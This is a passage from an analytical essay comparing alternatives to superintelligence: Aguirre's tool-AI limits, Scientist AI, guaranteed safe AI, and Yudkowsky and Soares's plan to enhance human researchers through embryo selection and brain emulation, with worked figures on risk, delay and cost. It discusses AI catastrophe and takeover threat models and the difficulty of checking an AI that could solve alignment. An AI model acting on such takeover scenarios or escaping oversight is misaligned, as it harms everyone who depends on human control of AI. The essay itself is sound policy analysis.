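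Aguirre describes the same pressure in Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, where he imagines a chief executive whose competitors use AI to make faster and better decisions. The executive delegates more and more, until the job consists of clicking "yes, go ahead". Aguirre thinks generals would face this pressure too. He sees it as a reason to apply limits to everyone, because a company that voluntarily limited itself to AI tools would lose.

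Whether tools would lose to agents depends partly on who pays for mistakes. Suppose each step earns $1, and one step in a hundred goes wrong unless a person checks it. A checked tool earns $6 an hour, while an unchecked agent earns $60 but makes an average of 0.6 mistakes in that hour.

| Cost of a mistake | Share the company pays | Agent's hourly profit | Tool's hourly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
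| $50 | All | $30 | $6 |
| $200 | All | A loss of $60 | $6 |
| $200 | A quarter | $30 | $6 |

In the last row, the agent does more harm than good, but the company still prefers it because most of the harm falls on other people. Strict liability would change that preference by making the company pay for that harm. It wouldn't deter a catastrophe that killed everyone, since nobody would be left to sue, so Aguirre's limit on computing would have to prevent one.

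Branwen also argues that agents will think better than tools, because they can choose which calculations to make, which data to study and which experiments to try. This is less of a problem for Bengio's design, because a Scientist AI could rank experiments by how much it would learn from them. But LLMs have recently improved fastest where developers let them try things and rewarded success, which supports Branwen's argument. If he is right, a ban on agents would make AI somewhat less intelligent as well as less convenient.

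Many companies and universities already build tool AI, but there is no barrier between tools and agents. No government had adopted Aguirre's limits by late 2026, and the leading companies were putting much of their effort into agents.

### How well each would replace superintelligence

Nobody has published a good estimate of how long any of these proposals would delay the benefits people expect from superintelligence, so the judgments in the table are rough.

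| Proposal | Would it deliver the benefits? | How much later? | Does it need a pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Many of the scientific ones, if it scales up | Unknown, since nobody has trained one | Not as a guardrail; probably, if it is to replace agents |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Only where people can specify what is safe | Perhaps a few years for secure software, much longer for open-ended research | Not for software; probably, if it is to replace frontier agents |
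| Tool AI | Many, but only as fast as people can check its work | No delay for today's tools; unknown for the hardest problems, such as ageing | It needs a lasting limit on agents |

The delay might be short for medicine. In the earlier drug example, superintelligence delivered the treatment in 7.5 years if trials stayed as slow as they are now. If Scientist AI made the research only five times faster instead of ten, because people had to carry out the experiments, the treatment would take eight years. The delay would be much longer if only superintelligence could shorten the trials or find a treatment at all.

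Tool AI can weaken the case for hurrying to superintelligence without matching what superintelligence would deliver. In Bostrom's model, a safer substitute that delivers much less can look like the worse option if the choice is permanent. Suppose a substitute were ready today with a 5 percent risk but extended life to only 700 years instead of 1,400. People could expect 665 more years, compared with 1,120 if they launched superintelligence at a 20 percent risk. But they could also use the substitute first and launch superintelligence later, when it was safer. If better tools lowered the death rate in the meantime, it could make sense to wait longer.

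Without a pause, the race between developers would be a bigger problem than the lost benefits. Suppose the leader is nine months ahead of its rivals. If a guardrail slowed its progress by 10 percent, its lead would last seven and a half years. If the leader instead switched to a safer design that took two years longer to build, its rivals would overtake it long before it finished. A guardrail is therefore much easier to adopt during a race, but it would probably be added to an LLM-based agent, so the industry would keep its present method.

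Bengio and his co-authors hope that safer AI would make an international agreement easier, because countries could give up the most dangerous systems and still get many of the benefits. Countries would then lose less by waiting. But a country that decided to race could use the same AI, so the agreement would still need inspections.

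## Consider raising human ability first

Bengio, Dalrymple and Aguirre want to change how AI is designed, while Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt work on superintelligence and then, among other projects, raise a generation of researchers intelligent enough to make it safe. Bostrom mentions this "crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses" only in a footnote, and none of his models includes it.

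### Why present researchers might not be enough

Yudkowsky and Soares think that the alignment problem has a solution but that today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution from one that merely convinces them. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares these researchers to alchemists, who sincerely believed they were learning to turn lead into gold. The world could survive an alchemist's mistakes, but a superintelligence has to be safe on what *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* calls the "first critical try", because a failure could leave nobody to try again.

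Many AI researchers hope that AI will solve the problem for them. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI clever enough to do so would already be dangerous, and that people couldn't check its answer. Chen and colleagues had agents that repaired ten faults, which is some evidence against this, but people already knew how to measure those faults.

Smarter humans would still share most people's basic motives, and others could follow their reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers who are one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann and who would notice when they were fooling themselves. These researchers would use the delay to replace the present method, designing a superintelligence they understood instead of growing one as engineers grow large language models.

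Einstein is their example of someone who reached the right answer from very little evidence. But in 1913 he published a mistaken version of his theory of gravity and defended it for about two years, so great intelligence doesn't guarantee the self-knowledge they are looking for. They say they are very uncertain that the plan would work, and claim only that it deserves far more money and research than it gets.

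### Embryo selection

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. A clinic can test the DNA of each one and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait from thousands of small genetic differences. To build a score for intelligence, geneticists compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results and give each genetic variant a tiny positive or negative weight. An embryo's score is the sum of the weights for the variants it carries. Companies already sell such embryo tests.

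A polygenic score can predict well among strangers but poorly between siblings. Parents who did well at school may pass on both their genes and a comfortable home, so the score partly predicts the home. A couple's embryos would all grow up in the same home, so that part of the prediction can't help choose between them. *What do polygenic scores really predict*, by researchers at King's College London, defends using differences between families for most predictions, but agrees that prediction within families matters for embryo selection.

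Siblings also vary less than strangers, since the genetic variance within a family is half that of the population. IQ has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15 points. If the part of a score that works between siblings explains a share R of the differences in IQ, the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos have a standard deviation of

s = 15 × √(R/2).

The expected gain is s times the average number of standard deviations by which the best embryo exceeds the mean. That number is 0.56 for the best of two embryos, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The gains diminish because an extra embryo helps only if it beats all the earlier ones, and the chance of that is one in ten for the tenth embryo and one in a thousand for the thousandth.

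*Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) assumed that s would be 7.5 points, which requires a score that explains half of all differences in IQ. A geneticist argues from a large study of siblings, in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, that R can't exceed 14 percent. The makers of a commercial score claim better results. In 4,642 pairs of siblings, their score kept 88 percent of the effect it had among strangers. After they corrected for the unreliability of a short test, the effect was strong enough to explain about 21 percent of differences in ability.

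| Embryos to choose from | Gain at the sceptic's limit | Gain with the commercial score | Gain on Shulman and Bostrom's assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 6 points | 7 points | 11.5 points |
| 100 | 10 points | 12 points | 19 points |
| 1,000 | 13 points | 16 points | 24 points |

Most of the gap between the sceptic and the company comes from the correction. That correction is reasonable, because a child's ability doesn't depend on how noisy the test is. But the company has kept its method secret, so nobody else can check the score properly. In a Live Science article (2026), critics complain that companies face few requirements to reveal the studies behind their services, and that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be.

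Academic results are weaker. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* (Lin and Plomin, 2025) found that a polygenic score explained 12 percent of differences in ability among young British adults and almost none among infants. According to *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence, cognitive abilities*, about half the predictive power of such scores comes from differences between families. If Lin and Plomin's score lost half its power between siblings, choosing the best of ten embryos would add only 3 or 4 IQ points. The loss varies a lot. For school achievement, *Within and between family genetic effects on educational achievement* (2025) attributes 10 to 65 percent of the prediction to family environment.

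The sceptical geneticist adds that even ten healthy embryos is an optimistic number. A person's IQ score typically differs by 8 points between two tests a month apart, which is more than the likely gain.

A small average gain matters more at the extremes. On a normal bell curve, about 32 people in a million have an IQ above 160. If parents used the commercial score to choose the best of ten embryos, that number would rise to roughly 140. But if the same curve held worldwide, about 260,000 people with an IQ above 160 would already be alive. Anyone who wants more brilliant people working on alignment could recruit some of them now rather than wait for selected embryos to grow up.

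That objection works against selecting embryos once, but Yudkowsky and Soares want people more capable than anyone now living. Shulman and Bostrom think a second technology could produce much larger changes. Scientists would turn stem cells from the best embryo into eggs or sperm, use them to make new embryos, select again and repeat, without waiting for each generation to grow up. Ignoring diminishing returns, five rounds at 11.5 points each would add 57 points, and five rounds with the commercial score would add about 37. Researchers have bred mice from eggs made from stem cells. Nobody knows whether the method would be safe in people, or whether scores derived from ordinary people would still work so far outside the normal range. Without repeated selection, Shulman and Bostrom expect embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years.

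### Brain emulation

Whole brain emulation would copy a person's brain into a computer. In principle, an emulated researcher could work faster than a living one and make copies of herself, so this approach wouldn't require waiting for children to grow up.

Anders Sandberg and Bostrom wrote the first detailed roadmap for brain emulation in 2008 and distinguished emulation from simulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can copy the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation would either remember the event or report that it had no such memory.

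The work has three stages.

1. **Recording.** Scientists measure the activity of neurons in a living brain, to learn how each one responds.
2. **Scanning and reconstruction.** After death, they fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice to produce a wiring diagram, called a connectome, and people correct its mistakes.
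3. **Simulation.** Programmers build a model with the same wiring, adjust it to fit the recordings, and test whether it predicts activity it has not seen. They can also connect it to a virtual body and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

All three have improved since 2008. Scientists can now record from about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, though not finely enough to catch every signal, and they have complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit flies. In 2024 Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the report, and his colleagues modelled more than 125,000 neurons of a fly's brain. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which neurons make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. A single graphics processor can now simulate a nervous system of that size.

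The fly model treats neurons as simple, nearly identical units, and it doesn't learn. Zanichelli and colleagues note that nobody has recorded every signal from nearly all the neurons of any animal's brain, and that scientists don't know which biological details an emulation can leave out. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem.

Cost is another obstacle. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion to pay people to correct the tracing. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. If the cost keeps halving about every five years, as it has on average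 since 1986, mapping a human brain will cost $10 billion in about 50 years. Better AI for tracing neurons could make that happen considerably sooner, so a halt that banned such tools would also delay emulation.

Emulation could also lead to the machines that Yudkowsky and Soares want to prevent. To make an emulation work, scientists must learn which features of the brain matter, and a company could use that knowledge to build a brain-like AI, the kind Byrnes fears most, long before anyone had copied a whole person. Some researchers hope that an AI with a brain's architecture would be easier to align, and a faithful copy of a kind person would at least start with that person's values. But if the copy could run at a hundred times human speed, it would take three months to do 25 years of research, possibly on self-improvement. Whoever controlled the copy's computers would have something close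 to a superintelligence, so launching the copy would need many of the same precautions as launching a superintelligence.

### A 25-year wait

A child conceived in 2027 could be a 25-year-old researcher in about 2053. At today's rate, about 1.55 billion people would die in 25 years, equal to 19 percent of the people now alive.

How far the launch risk must fall to justify that wait depends on whom we count. Suppose a successful launch would save everyone then living. If the risk is p₀ today and p₁ after the wait, waiting leads to fewer deaths among people alive today when

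p₁ < (p₀ − 0.19) / 0.81.

On the impersonal view, the downside of the wait is only about a 2.5 percent chance of human extinction, if the background risk is 0.1 percent a year.

| Launch risk today | Highest acceptable risk after 25 years, for people alive today | Highest acceptable risk after 25 years, counting future generations |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 38% | 49% |
| 95% | 94% | 94.9% |

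If the risk from launching is 95 percent, even a tiny reduction justifies the wait, because nearly everyone who died during the wait would have died in the launch anyway. If the risk is 20 percent, the enhanced researchers would have to remove almost all of it to justify the wait for people alive today. With the higher death rate in Bostrom's basic model, a 50 percent risk would have to fall to 9 percent, and no reduction from 20 percent would be enough.

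These figures are too favorable to the plan, because a 25-year-old has barely started work and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the research to take years or decades. If the plan took ten years longer, a 50 percent risk would have to fall to 32 percent for the delay to be worthwhile for people alive today. If the risk started at 20 percent, even eliminating it would not be enough.

In the table, the enhanced researchers also get credit for everything that happens in the meantime. If ordinary researchers cut the risk by a tenth each year, a 50 percent risk would fall below 4 percent by 2053, leaving the enhanced researchers little to do. With a cut of only 1 percent a year, the risk would still be 39 percent, and the enhanced researchers would matter a great deal. The plan therefore makes most sense to people who agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that present researchers are making almost no progress.

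Yudkowsky and Soares add that if smarter scientists made medicine advance much faster, people would have less reason to hurry to build superintelligence. Faster medical progress could save lives after 2053, but it would come too late for most of the 1.55 billion.

### Consent and inequality

A child selected as an embryo can't agree to be part of a plan to save the world. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, warns that parents may expect too much of children they chose for a score, treat them as products, and encourage stigma against people who lack the chosen traits. He thinks governments should consider a ban, perhaps with later exceptions for serious diseases that begin in adulthood. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* reports that professional societies say the tests are not ready for clinics. *Iterated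 embryo selection* cites surveys in which only 13 to 28 percent of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom reply that IVF was about as unpopular before the first IVF baby was born in 1978.

The benefits would also be unequal. IVF is expensive, and the geneticists who build these scores have mostly studied people of European descent. The commercial score had only 66 percent of its usual effect in African American children and 59 percent in East Asian American children. Public funding could lower the price of IVF, but only new studies of other groups could make the scores work as well for them.

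Cleverer people would not necessarily be better people, either. A commenter on *New cause area: human intelligence amplification* fears "unaligned" superintelligent humans, driven by tribal loyalty and bias, and wants research on moral enhancement first. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a small group might try to seize power. They would raise intelligence slowly, choose people who were visibly kind, and put them in an institution with good incentives. But nobody can choose an embryo's character in advance, and a kind child may grow up not wanting to do alignment research. The programme would need many more children than the number of researchers it hoped to produce, and it would have to let any of them refuse.

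### Whether a pause could last that long

The most common objection is that superintelligence will arrive first. In *FAQ: isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, a supporter of human enhancement replies that nobody can be confident of that, even over 15 years, and that enhancement research is underfunded as a result. This reply justifies a modest investment in enhancement, but not relying on it. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect enhanced humans to win a race against AI companies, and say the companies must stop first.

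A stop would have to last far longer than the ten years of Plan A. If an agreement has a 10 percent chance of collapsing each year, it has only a 7 percent chance of lasting 25 years. For an even chance of lasting that long, the yearly risk would have to stay below about 2.7 percent. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles lasted 32 years, so this is possible. But any halt lasting decades would have to restrict research on algorithms as well as chips.

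Enhancing adults would shorten the wait more than any other method. The reading list on Yudkowsky and Soares's website includes an argument that gene editing could make an adult considerably more intelligent, and speculation that connecting brains to computers could do the same. Both methods are still largely conjecture, but if either worked within a few years, a pause of ten years, instead of 25, could be long enough for the new researchers to start work.
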